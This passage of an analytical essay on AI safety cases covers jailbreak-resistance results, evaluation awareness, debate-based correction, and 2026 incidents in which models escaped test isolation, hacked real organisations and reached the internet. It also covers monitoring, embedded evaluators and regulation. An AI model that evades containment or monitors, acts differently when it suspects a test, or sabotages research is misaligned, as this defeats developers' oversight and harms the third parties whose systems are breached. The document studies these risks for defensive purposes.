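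Persistence matters even more. With a $20 million threshold, safeguards that take 500 hours to defeat pass easily in the middle column and fail badly in the right-hand one. Doubling the novices' persistence multiplies the harm by seven, while doubling the number of attempts only doubles it. Red-teamers can measure E, at least for people like themselves, but the developer has to ask experts for nearly everything else. The example safety case offers only "expert assessment" as evidence that the model's inputs are conservative. Clymer and colleagues accept that these inputs are highly uncertain but argue that an uncertain model is usually better than none.

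Once someone publishes a jailbreak, E drops to almost nothing for everybody else. Anthropic expected highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks to be available on no more than one day in every five to ten. If the figure is one day in ten, and harm occurs at the unguarded rate on those days, the average harm in the example with 500 hours and the less persistent novices rises from $16 million to about $35 million a year. More than half of that comes from the days with a public jailbreak. This estimate is crude, because someone who needs weeks of help may get little from one day of access, or may save up their questions for it. Still, it suggests that finding and fixing jailbreaks quickly can matter as much as making them hard to discover. Anthropic said it could often adjust its classifiers within one to ten days.

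The choice of baseline can also make a weak safeguard look harmless. If a rival's model already helps attackers, releasing a second poorly guarded model adds little to the total risk, so each company could use the others' models to excuse its own. Anthropic avoided this by comparing the risk with a world where attackers had only the kinds of tools available in 2023.

### What test attacks have found

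*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the first large test of Anthropic's classifiers. In it, 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,700 hours attacking a prototype (90% interval roughly 3,200 to 7,400). Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak and paid out $95,000 in total, but nobody found a universal jailbreak.

The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, too much for a commercial product. Sharma and colleagues then built a practical version that blocked over 95% of automated jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for a model without classifiers. But the human red team had not attacked that version, so the best evidence that the classifiers resist attack and the best evidence that they are practical to use came from different systems.

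Anthropic later ran a public challenge. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, four got past them on all eight, after an average of 50 hours. Anthropic pointed out that these were also earlier classifiers, trained to block chemical weapons, while those deployed with Claude Opus 4 initially covered only biological weapons. If 10,000 equally capable people tried after release, the same success rate would produce about 120 universal jailbreaks, and a single one posted online could let others get past the safeguards too.

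*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that in more than 1,700 hours of attacks on a newer system, no attack got answers to all eight questions that were as detailed as an unguarded model's. Participants in the bounty programme had also failed to do this against an intermediate version, but experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and a lot of effort. A bounty that nobody wins is therefore weak evidence that a system can resist attackers with better tools than the participants had.

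The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has found universal jailbreaks for every system it has tested. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert used a publicly known flaw to defeat the first system's safeguards against biological misuse in 10 minutes. Defeating the second system's safeguards required a new attack and took more than seven hours. AISI expects a novice would need far longer.

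This progress has been uneven. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that finding a jailbreak took five hours for biological misuse but 10 minutes for other harmful content. The Decoder reported that in 2026 AISI's researchers took six hours to find a jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request they tried. OpenAI updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem kept AISI from verifying the final version.

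FAR.AI measured attacks in money instead of hours. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that testers found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated cost of $14,000. Jailbreaking Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro cost under $300, and only $24 in Grok's weakest area. The $14,000 figure is good news, but the novice in Clymer's example has up to $30,000, so the test does not rule out that this novice could jailbreak even the two most resistant models. An attacker can also choose whichever sufficiently capable model has the weakest safeguards.

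Anthropic's further defence was that a jailbreak may make the model less useful. It asked 24 people without biology experience to plan how to acquire an infectious virus. Those using a jailbroken model did no better than those with only internet search, while those with an unguarded model did significantly better. Each group had eight people, and Anthropic warned against assuming that other jailbreaks would reduce the model's usefulness as much. PulseAugur, a news aggregator, summarises a 2026 paper, *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, as finding that sophisticated jailbreaks now reduce models' abilities very little. Jerry Wei, who co-wrote the paper, also worked on Anthropic's classifiers. A safety case that still relies on jailbreaks degrading a model's answers needs new evidence that they do.

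### Why an assumed attacker goes out of date

Better tools let someone with a science degree and a few months to spare do more each year. AISI found that non-experts using frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory protocol as people using only the internet. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo warns that attackers with fewer resources will be "increasingly empowered by AI models themselves". The boundaries between RAND's security levels depend on what attackers such as amateurs or crime syndicates can do, so a company can drop a level as those attackers become more capable, even if its own security stays the same.

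The change has been especially fast in hacking. AISI tracks the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete reliably. According to The Decoder, AISI estimated in November 2025 that this length doubled every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised its estimate to 4.7 months, which is nearly a sixfold increase in a year. Two newer models then substantially exceeded that trend.

AISI said in its trends report that models still struggled with realistic multi-stage attacks. In *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*, Kovacs (2026) reports that by December 2026 two OpenAI models, GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra, had beaten the hardest simulated network AISI had built.

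AI can also attack the safeguards. In February 2026 AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If software finds the jailbreaks, seven hours of an expert's time is no longer a very good measure of how hard the safeguards are to break. A cost in dollars is more useful, but the estimate needs a date, because the price of the same attack will probably fall.

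Anthropic promised to reassess its argument at least once a year, and to investigate and act within 30 days of learning about a change that could seriously weaken it. A yearly review alone looks too slow for attackers who improve this quickly. The 30-day rule is better if someone notices the change. A safety case could also set an expiry date for its assumptions about attackers, after which the developer would have to justify them again or stop relying on them.

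Even good safeguards on a closed model may only delay misuse. AISI found that leading open-weight models, which anyone can download, perform about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Users can remove an open model's safeguards with little effort. In its trends report, AISI calls the delay an "adaptation buffer", during which defenders can fix weaknesses and governments can prepare. These months may be very valuable if defenders use them, but the buffer is also a reason to set a deadline for those repairs.

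### What a stricter safeguard costs

The practical version of Anthropic's first classifiers raised the model's refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 3,800 extra refusals per million conversations, and increased the computing power needed to run it by 23.7%. The prototype had refused roughly 440,000 per million. The 2026 system flagged only 0.05% of traffic, or 500 per million. Cunningham and colleagues also report that it needed about one-fortieth of the computing power of an earlier classifier in the same study. That classifier had used about 50% more than the previous generation, so if the previous generation added 23.7%, the 2026 system adds around 1%.

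Better engineering therefore made a larger safety margin practical, whereas aircraft designers can rarely increase theirs without adding weight. A developer that can make attacks harder with little effort has little excuse for guarding only against the attacker it first had in mind.

These averages don't show which users are wrongly blocked most often. Most people never ask about viruses, but a virologist may do so all day. Anthropic's release version blocked 72.3% of the items in a test of practical virology, although the test leaves out some clearly hazardous information. When Anthropic retrained a classifier to stop new jailbreaks, wrongful blocking on one set of advanced biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. Anthropic thought adding harmless biology examples to the training data would probably lower that rate.

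Security defenders have a similar complaint, because looking for flaws in their own networks takes much the same knowledge as attacking someone else's. Refusing both requests leaves the defender worse off, while the attacker may switch to a model with weaker safeguards. Scale AI's test set *Fortress* therefore scores models on both giving useful answers and blocking harmful ones. Clymer and colleagues warn that overly conservative evaluations risk "crying wolf" and burdening companies for no benefit.

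Developers usually use trusted access to be strict with the public without stopping a vaccine laboratory's work. Anthropic, for example, exempts some organisations from certain classifiers after checking that they are legitimate, have basic security and have followed its rules in the past. It keeps monitoring them and can switch the classifiers back on. Anthropic took a similar approach to hacking when it limited its Claude Mythos model to a small group of users.

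Such schemes give attackers another way to gain access, by passing the checks or stealing an approved user's credentials. Anthropic considered this unlikely because of its vetting, security requirements and monitoring for leaked keys. The schemes also favour established institutions. Anthropic offered exemptions to organisations it already had a relationship with, which is little help to a student or an independent security researcher. The developer decides who may do certain kinds of research with its model, and people it turns down usually can't appeal to anyone outside the company.

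Outsiders also struggle to judge or improve the safeguards. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a GovAI report, notes that there is no agreed way to tell whether safeguards work or how much stronger they should become as models improve. FAR.AI has proposed a minimum standard built from defences that some developers already use.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) complain in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that researchers who discover jailbreaks have no safe and reliable way to report them to companies. Anthropic pays for reports through its bounty programme, but only people it invites can take part. A researcher who fears the consequences of reporting a jailbreak may keep quiet, and the developer's estimate of risk will then stay low even though the safeguard is already broken.

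## The gap between how frontier models are tested and how they are used

An AI model can cause harm that no user asked for, for example by falsifying the results of research it is helping with. Its developer therefore has to worry about the model itself as well as outsiders who try to misuse it. Most evidence about whether a model will cause such harm unprompted comes from tests, and tests predict the behavior of a frontier model less reliably than they predict the performance of a dike or an aircraft wing.

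One reason is that the model may recognise a test and behave better than it otherwise would.

Models also handle far more requests in use than in testing. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one of every 10 million requests. A test of 10,000 requests has a 0.1% chance of revealing this. If users then send 100 million requests a day, it will happen about ten times a day, even if their requests are exactly like those in the test.

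An agent also creates some of the conditions it works in, because each action affects what it encounters next. If one step in every 1,000 is one the testers didn't anticipate, about 2% of 20-step test tasks will contain such a step, compared with 39% of 500-step tasks. After that step, the agent may be working with files or permissions that weren't in any test.

The shift can begin before the model is released. Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the final version, shortly before release. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models covertly work against their developers, points out in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that some of the most severe risks may arise earlier, while a developer's own staff are using the model. It adds that many risks depend as much on the company's monitors and procedures as on the model.

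### Attempts to measure the gap

In December 2026, AISI reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. An alignment evaluation tests whether a model pursues the goals its developers intended.

This figure doesn't show that the model behaved differently in those cases, but Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) mentions joint work with OpenAI which found that awareness of evaluation and oversight affects what models do. A cautious developer might therefore ignore good behaviour whenever the model suspects a test. If it suspected a test 96% of the time, only 400 of 10,000 tests would count. Passing all 400 would put the upper limit on its failure rate at about 0.75%, 25 times the limit of 0.03% from passing 10,000 tests that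 all counted.

That may be too harsh. A model that suspects it is being tested as often in real use as in tests has no obvious reason to behave differently in the two settings, so the developer also needs to know how often it has that suspicion in real use. But a model might suspect a test without writing that down, which would make even the 400 tests doubtful.

Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, addressed the difference in scale. For each test query, they estimated the probability that the model would produce a particular harmful response, even when that probability was too low for the response to appear in an ordinary test. They found that the highest of these probabilities rises predictably with the number of queries. By extrapolating this trend, they could forecast behaviour such as helping with dangerous chemistry across up to 1,000 times as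 many queries as they had tested.

Wemelsfelder used a similar method on the tides at Hook of Holland, which has the same weakness. The forecast is reliable only if the pattern continues beyond the data and later queries resemble the test queries. A developer can use it to predict what would happen with more requests of the same kind, but not with different ones.

A developer can make tests more like real use by building them from past conversations with users. The developer removes personal details, cuts each conversation off before the last reply, and has the new model write that reply. The new model should find these tests harder to recognise because real users wrote the messages. The method works less well for agents. The record of an agent's task shows only what followed from the old model's actions. If the new model acts differently, for example by changing a different file, the developer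 has to simulate what happens next, and the model may recognise from the simulation that it is being tested. The record also can't include kinds of request that users have yet to make.

### Correcting the model during use

A developer that can't predict the shift could try to correct the model's errors as they happen. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines a safety case that relies on such correction. The case covers an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage the work by producing false results. The agent works in an offline data centre. Staff send it questions, it runs for a fixed period such as 12 hours, and it sends back something like a research paper. The company then resets the data centre.

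The agent may be better at research than the people who judge it, so they can't simply mark its answers. In training, one AI system defends an answer by breaking it into smaller claims, and another estimates how likely each of these is to be true. Human judgement, or a simulation of it, settles the smallest claims, and the developer rewards the systems accordingly. The safety case then makes four claims:

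1. Training has taught the systems to play this debate game about as well as they can.
2. Systems that play it that well give wrong answers in at most a small share of cases, ε′.
3. During deployment, the error rate stays below a slightly higher limit, ε.
4. The agent can't cause an unacceptable outcome at an error rate of ε.

The third claim concerns deployment shift. To support it, Buhl and colleagues continue the debates after deployment. The systems debate every answer and action, and the developer retrains the model on the results after every k steps. If unfamiliar questions make the agent less honest, it starts losing debates and the next round of training corrects it, so nobody has to choose a radius in advance.

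Errors can still do damage before retraining corrects them. Let ρ be the largest loss that any single decision can cause. A shift can then cause a loss of up to ρk before the next retraining. Buhl and colleagues call a setting low-stakes if ρk is small compared with everything at stake. With a perfect training objective, the total loss over T decisions, compared with an aligned system, is at most proportional to ρk√T. The loss per decision is therefore at most proportional to ρk/√T, which shrinks as the agent makes more decisions. The table sets the constant of proportionality to 1.

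| Worst cost of one decision (ρ) | Decisions between retraining (k) | Possible loss before retraining | Limit on average loss per decision, over a million decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 10 | $1,000 | $1 |
| $100 | 1,000 | $100,000 | $100 |
| $1 billion | 10 | $10 billion | $10 million |

The guarantee is useful in the first row. In the second, retraining is so infrequent that the limit equals the worst cost of a single decision, so it guarantees nothing. In the third, more frequent retraining would not solve the problem. Even if the developer retrained after every decision, the first bad one could cost $1 billion before retraining could correct the model.

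A limit on the average error rate also doesn't restrict when the errors happen. Suppose the agent takes a million actions in 1,000 equal sessions, with an error rate of 0.1%, and ten errors in one session are enough to ruin an important project. If the errors fall at random, the chance of ten or more in a given session is about 1 in 9 million. But a model with harmful goals could make ten errors in one session and still keep its average below the limit.

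Buhl and colleagues allow for this by assuming that every error has the worst possible outcome, as if a skilled adversary had chosen it. They rely on the offline data centre and the regular resets to keep even those outcomes tolerable. They say the third claim fails in settings where a few errors can do great harm. In those settings, the developer would need evidence that the model had not faked good behaviour during training, which would be much harder to get.

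They don't think anyone can yet make a strong argument of this kind, even for low-stakes uses. Nobody knows how to show that a model has not held back some of its strategies during training. In experiments, debate has improved judges' accuracy when the debaters had information that the judges lacked, but not when debaters and judges knew much the same.

### Models that were not as isolated as their developers thought

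The debate sketch can treat errors as low-stakes largely because the agent has no connection to the outside world. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both discovered that models they believed were isolated could reach real systems.

While testing its models' hacking skills, Anthropic told them that they were in a simulation. It had assumed that the test environment was closed, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet, and they broke into real organisations' systems. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic did not accept its own mistake as a full excuse for the models' behaviour, which it judged misaligned because they had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

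Under this stricter standard, a model should behave safely even when its developer has wrongly told it that nothing is at stake. A model that wrongly believes it is being tested may also behave worse, doing things it would refuse to do in real use. Before every run, the developer should check from inside the test environment that nothing outside it is reachable.

OpenAI had a similar incident during its own hacking tests, which it ran with the models' safeguards reduced. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, its models got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure. They also compromised systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, though nobody had told them to target it.

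Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that, according to chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI was not running monitoring on the model because it had underestimated what the model could do. TEPCO at least had an outside hazard to estimate, whereas the system OpenAI was testing broke the conditions of its own test.

OpenAI replaced the assumption with compulsory monitoring of all reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. The monitors sample every token (a word or piece of a word that the model processes) and are meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. They add about 20% to the computing power needed. Constantin also reports that OpenAI paused about two weeks of reinforcement learning.

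On 20 September, an agent in another OpenAI training run reached the public internet and used a public chatbot. OpenAI had meant it to search only an offline copy of the web. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company's explanation: "Our safety case assumed that the model could not access the live internet". OpenAI had also assumed in the safety case that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. It stopped the run, then paused all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The conditions for ending the pause were that OpenAI confirm the repair and have red teams attack the system again. The pause ended on 1 October.

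The safety case was useful even though it was wrong. OpenAI had written down what it was assuming, so when the assumption failed, it was clear that the argument no longer supported the training. By contrast, TEPCO kept its plant running while it waited for a review of its 2008 tsunami calculation.

In October OpenAI announced that it would no longer let frontier models access the internet during training (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*). This sounds much like the assumption that had just failed, but OpenAI has planned for it to fail again. Work stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, and OpenAI can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order (日本時事新聞, 2026, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内*). Japan's nuclear rules changed in a similar way after Fukushima.

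A fast halt is only valuable if detection is fast too. If an alert takes 30 minutes, a 35-second halt adds less than 2% to the time the model has to act. In the debate sketch's terms, the number of actions between an error and its correction depends mainly on how quickly the monitors detect the error.

### OpenAI's guidelines for safety cases

OpenAI published guidelines for safety cases on 28 September, while the pause was still in force. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety documents before anyone continues a frontier reinforcement learning run. It describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star", because each new level of capability adds complexity that makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

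A Chinese news report, 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes OpenAI's safety guidelines for AI training. A safety case should cover how OpenAI trains the model to behave well, contains it and monitors it. Staff should track whether the model recognises tests and adjusts its behaviour. They should also keep attacking their own sandboxes (the closed environments in which models run) to find weaknesses. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert within a set time, the training run stops automatically.

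Another staff member then looks for weaknesses in the safety case, assesses the risk independently, and writes a "dissent report", which the training team must answer. Senior leaders, including a research head or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the result, and any one of them can veto the run. A dissent report might have preserved the minority view that Japan's tsunami method left out.

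The guidelines also call for a plan to pause every affected run if a newly found problem, such as a security flaw, might invalidate the safety case. Like Anthropic's 30-day rule, the plan depends on someone noticing the problem.

These rules specify who checks the argument and when a run must stop, but they leave the design basis to whoever writes each safety case. Containment has to hold against a model of some assumed ability, and OpenAI has already underestimated that ability once. Monitors should catch a high share of known kinds of misbehaviour, but somebody still has to decide how high that share must be and what to do about unknown kinds. None of the rules sets a tolerated failure rate. The people with a veto all work for the company, which loses time and money whenever they use it. OpenAI tries to offset this by making safety part of the performance reviews of those in charge of training.

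OpenAI reviews a model before each step to wider use, because the conditions a model operates in change most when many more people start to use it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. During research, the main protection is the sandbox. Before and during internal deployment, when staff use the model, OpenAI tests its alignment and monitors it closely. For external deployment, OpenAI adds protection against misuse and misalignment at scale.

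Each review is a natural time to ask how the next group's use will differ from the last group's. But use also changes within a stage. If staff start giving an agent week-long tasks instead of hour-long ones, or connect it to new tools, it may face conditions the last review didn't cover. A good rule would require a new review for those changes too.

### Outside assessors

In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's systems. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the first four evaluators.

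Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months. In Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), it lists four claims that a developer must be able to make confidently before it can safely continue:

- Training did not reward the model for subverting its developers.
- Strong tests suggest that the model has no tendency to do so.
- The model never attempted it while staff were using it.
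- Monitors would detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

Only the third claim is directly about use, and it depends on the fourth. If staff gave a model a million tasks and monitors that catch every attempt at subversion found none, the rule of three would put the true rate below 3 in a million. If the monitors caught only one attempt in ten, the limit would be 30 in a million. If the model could tell when the monitors would miss an attempt, the clean record would not support any limit.

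The other assessors will examine the gap in different ways. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes OpenAI's plan for METR, a research organisation, to search the company's largest reinforcement learning run for failures that existing tests and monitors missed. Goodfire will study the insides of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers. Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, will spend six weeks examining how well OpenAI's alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception, and can read safety case documents.

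Critics say the access falls short of Altman's promise. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complains that only two of the four assessors seem free to talk to employees. None can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no standards yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors, and that they can ask to speak to more people. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI chose credible assessors but has not kept the promise. Transluce, one of the assessors, describes its access as not comparable to an employee's in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

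The limits on publication may matter as much. Transluce is not allowed to publish results about models that only OpenAI's staff use, although the Hugging Face incident involved a model that OpenAI had not released. It can give its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can say publicly if OpenAI's restrictions affected its conclusions. Apollo Research can also explain what it was unable to assess. So the public will at least know roughly where evidence is missing, which is more than GAO could learn from NRC's decisions on weapons, because NRC did not explain them.

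Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that assessors try to verify or disprove developers' safety claims. An assessor could confirm a claim about normal office use even though the model is about to run unattended for a week. If developers alone write the claims, they still choose how much shift to cover. OpenAI has agreed to have the four claims on Apollo Research's list tested, which moves part of that choice outside the company. The list does not specify the range of conditions in which the claims must hold.

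### An objection from safety engineers

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) objects that AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" without enough of the method. In established industries, engineers begin a safety case when development starts and keep it up to date until they retire the system. AI safety cases have mostly argued from tests on a finished model, so the model counts as safe because its developer found nothing wrong with it. An aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its design, and tests are only one part of the argument. Feakins and colleagues warn that the AI version could become "paper safety", a document used merely to approve what a company already planned to do.

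This criticism fits the older AI safety cases better than the recent ones. OpenAI's guidelines apply during training and cover the choice of data and rewards. The debate sketch takes its main evidence from a theory of how training works, and includes continued correction of the model after deployment. But Feakins and colleagues also object to separate safety cases for separate stages, because decisions at one stage affect the others. OpenAI's approach is open to that complaint, because the team that designs the sandbox needs to know if the training team rewards a model for finding ways around obstacles.

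AI developers can also reply that they have to rely more heavily on tests than engine designers do. Engine designers know from long experience which decisions prevent failures, while nobody knows nearly as much about which training decisions make a model honest. That is a fair explanation of the developers' practice, but it is also a reason to put less trust in the result.

The reply is much weaker for the incidents of 2026. Developers could have asked, without a theory of honesty, what would happen if a test environment turned out to have an internet connection, or if a model were more capable than expected while its monitor was switched off. Before a system is running, safety engineers routinely ask such questions about every barrier they rely on.

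## Who sets the margin under AI laws and proposals

The European Union asks developers of the most capable AI models to keep a safety margin, but lets them decide how wide it should be. The request appears in the safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025), which independent experts drafted to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. Signing the code is voluntary.

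A company that signs has to judge whether its model's systemic risks, roughly the risks of very large-scale harm, are acceptable. For each risk it normally defines tiers of capability, including at least one that the model has not reached, and explains how it will use them to decide. Measure 4.1 then requires a margin that allows for three things:

- The model may become more capable after the company assesses it.
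- The tests may miss some of what the model can already do.
- Someone, or the model itself, may defeat the safeguards.

Suppose a risk becomes unacceptable once a model can complete 50% of a set of dangerous tasks, and the model completes 30% in tests. One company adds 5 percentage points for later improvement and 5 for weak testing, gets 40% and releases the model. A more cautious company adds 10 and 15, gets 55% and does not release it. Both have included a margin, and the code contains no number for judging which of them is wrong.

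The margin only has to be "appropriate", which the glossary defines as suitable and necessary for the purpose. Companies can meet that standard by following best practice, which the glossary defines as whatever is "accepted amongst providers" of such models. A thin margin would therefore count as best practice if every company kept one.

The code mentions one thing companies could measure, the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". If a company had made 20 earlier assessments, and later testing raised the score by 12 points or less in 19 of them, a 12-point margin would have been enough 95% of the time. That record would give the company a reason for its number, but the margin could be too small if later testing raised the scores of new models more than it had raised those of old ones.

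The code is equally unspecific about attackers. Measure 5.1 calls for safeguards that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", such as jailbreaks and fine-tuning attacks (extra training that removes a model's safeguards), but doesn't specify the attacker's budget, skill level or hours. For theft, Measure 6.1 has the company name the attackers its security should stop, which must include outsiders who don't work for a state, insiders, and any others the company expects. The measure doesn't specify how sophisticated an insider the company has to plan for, and Anthropic's 2025 standard left out sophisticated insiders.

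Measure 7.2 is probably the most useful of these requirements. The company must report its margins and list the foreseeable conditions in which its justification would no longer hold. One such condition would be a model in training reaching the internet, which OpenAI had assumed could not happen. The company must update its report if a listed condition occurs. It must also do so after a serious incident or a material change in how people use the model, so a problem missing from the list can still trigger an update. If the company deliberately changes the model, it must finish the update before releasing the change. In other cases it has a "reasonable amount of time", which is a vague deadline when the whole justification may no longer hold.

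### What the AI Office can demand

The European Commission has been able to enforce these obligations through its AI Office since 2 August 2026. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) lists three powers: to demand documents, to run its own evaluations and to request corrective measures. The company normally has to send its report by the time it puts the model on the market, but it doesn't have to wait for approval, unlike a driverless taxi company expanding its territory in California.

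Martino Lena, writing three months after the powers took effect, mentions no dispute over a company's margin. Outsiders might not hear of one, because under the code companies are asked to publish summaries of their reports only where that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks, and they may remove sensitive information.

She objects that the AI Office has to enforce definitions it has little power over. One of her examples comes from the system card, or safety report, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. When the model refused a dangerous task in a test of its abilities, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, assuming the model could have done the task.

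Such a choice can have a large effect. Suppose a model completes 20 of 100 tasks, fails 50 and refuses 30. It scores 50% if refusals count as successes and 20% if they count as failures. If the limit is 50%, as in the earlier example, the scoring rule alone determines whether the model reaches it. OpenAI made the cautious choice and disclosed it. But its system card does not describe the choice as a judgement about which mistake is worse, the kind of judgement Douglas found in the counting of tumours in rat livers.

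OpenAI's decision to release Astra is harder to defend as a purely methodological choice. The company reported that Astra's reasoning had become more difficult to monitor, but released the model anyway, relying mainly on its underlying alignment. Better tests could measure how much monitoring had deteriorated, but they couldn't determine how much deterioration is acceptable.

Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office publish a taxonomy of the points in a model's life where developers have to make such judgements. Companies would place each decision in the taxonomy and state the principle behind it. The office could then compare companies and question the outliers. She doesn't want regulators to dictate the answers, because she thinks fixed standards are too optimistic for a technology that moves this fast. A company could therefore disclose a very thin margin at the correct point in the taxonomy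 and still keep it. The taxonomy would make that margin easier to challenge, but the office would still need grounds for calling it too thin.

### Four places to put the decision

American and British lawmakers have proposed several alternatives. California's SB 53 became law in 2025, while the federal and British measures in the table are only proposals.

| Who sets the margin | Law or proposal | Best argument for it |
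|---|---|---|
| The developer, which discloses it | California's SB 53 | Developers know most about their models, and disclosure produces evidence for later laws |
| A regulator | The MONITOR Act; a federal hazard scale | All companies face the same requirement, and none can relax it to release sooner |
| Outside evaluators | Independent verifiers, as in the FRONTIER Act | They can have the necessary skill without profiting from the release |
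| Elected government | A House of Commons committee's recommendations | How much risk to accept is a political question, and voters can remove whoever answers it badly |

Under SB 53, the **developer** sets the margin. Companies design their own precautions and disclose the evidence for them, and government bodies check their claims. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, defends this approach. Governments may lock in rules that don't work if they act early, or leave people exposed if they wait. SB 53 is meant to ease this problem by producing evidence that later laws can draw on. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

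SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. But *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) points out that the law penalises a developer only for failing to follow its own framework. On that reading, California could penalise a company that promised a threefold compute buffer and kept a twofold one, but not a company that never promised a buffer, which gives companies a legal reason to promise less.

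Disclosure also helps only if someone can check it. Brundage et al. (2026) warn that people outside the leading companies have no reliable way to test those companies' safety and security claims.

**A regulator.** *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills before Congress that would each create a Commerce Department regulator with the power to block dangerous models. Under Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, a company would need approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and require models to meet government standards before internal or external use.

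Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months. In February, the UK AI Security Institute estimated that the length of cyber tasks models can complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, it would grow about 14-fold by the time the standards apply. But the bill would give the commerce secretary emergency powers to halt a model almost immediately.

A regulator can also publish hazard levels in advance instead of judging each model separately. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned American proposal, would have scientific, defence, intelligence and health agencies write a common hazard scale within six months. The scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, with required safeguards for each level. Federal examiners based at the companies would check that the safeguards matched the risk.

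The proposal is modeled on nuclear hazard categories and biosafety levels, and argues that without a common scale, regulators can't set requirements and examiners can't enforce them. That is a good reason to have a scale, but one for AI would be harder to apply. A nuclear facility's category depends largely on how much radioactive material it holds, which inspectors can measure. An AI model's level would depend on tests that may miss some of its capabilities, so the agencies would need their own margin.

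A government that sets the margin may not make its decision public. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #79*, report that the White House is not releasing its framework for evaluating frontier capabilities. Some secrecy may be justified, but companies and critics will have the same trouble that GAO had with the nuclear regulator's unstated criteria. A legal duty also doesn't have to contain a number. According to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), senators discussed letting the commerce secretary ask developers for proof that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, which would require someone to decide what was reasonable.

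**Outside evaluators.** The MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts both rely on independent verification organisations to evaluate AI systems. Hashim and colleagues describe the FRONTIER Act as the least prescriptive of the three bills, with no binding federal safety standards. Without such standards, verifiers would have more influence over the margin because they would have to decide how much evidence was enough. The White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors.

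A developer that chooses and pays its auditor may prefer one that is easily satisfied. Auditors also have little settled science to rely on. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) find no stable scientific consensus on the subject and say that new AI safety practices often conflict with established risk management. Two auditors could therefore reach different verdicts on the same model without either making a mistake.

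The EU code gives independent evaluators some protection. A company has to give them access to its most capable released models, and normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. Because the rule covers models already on the market, it would be less useful to Transluce, which agreed not to publish results about models that only OpenAI's staff use.

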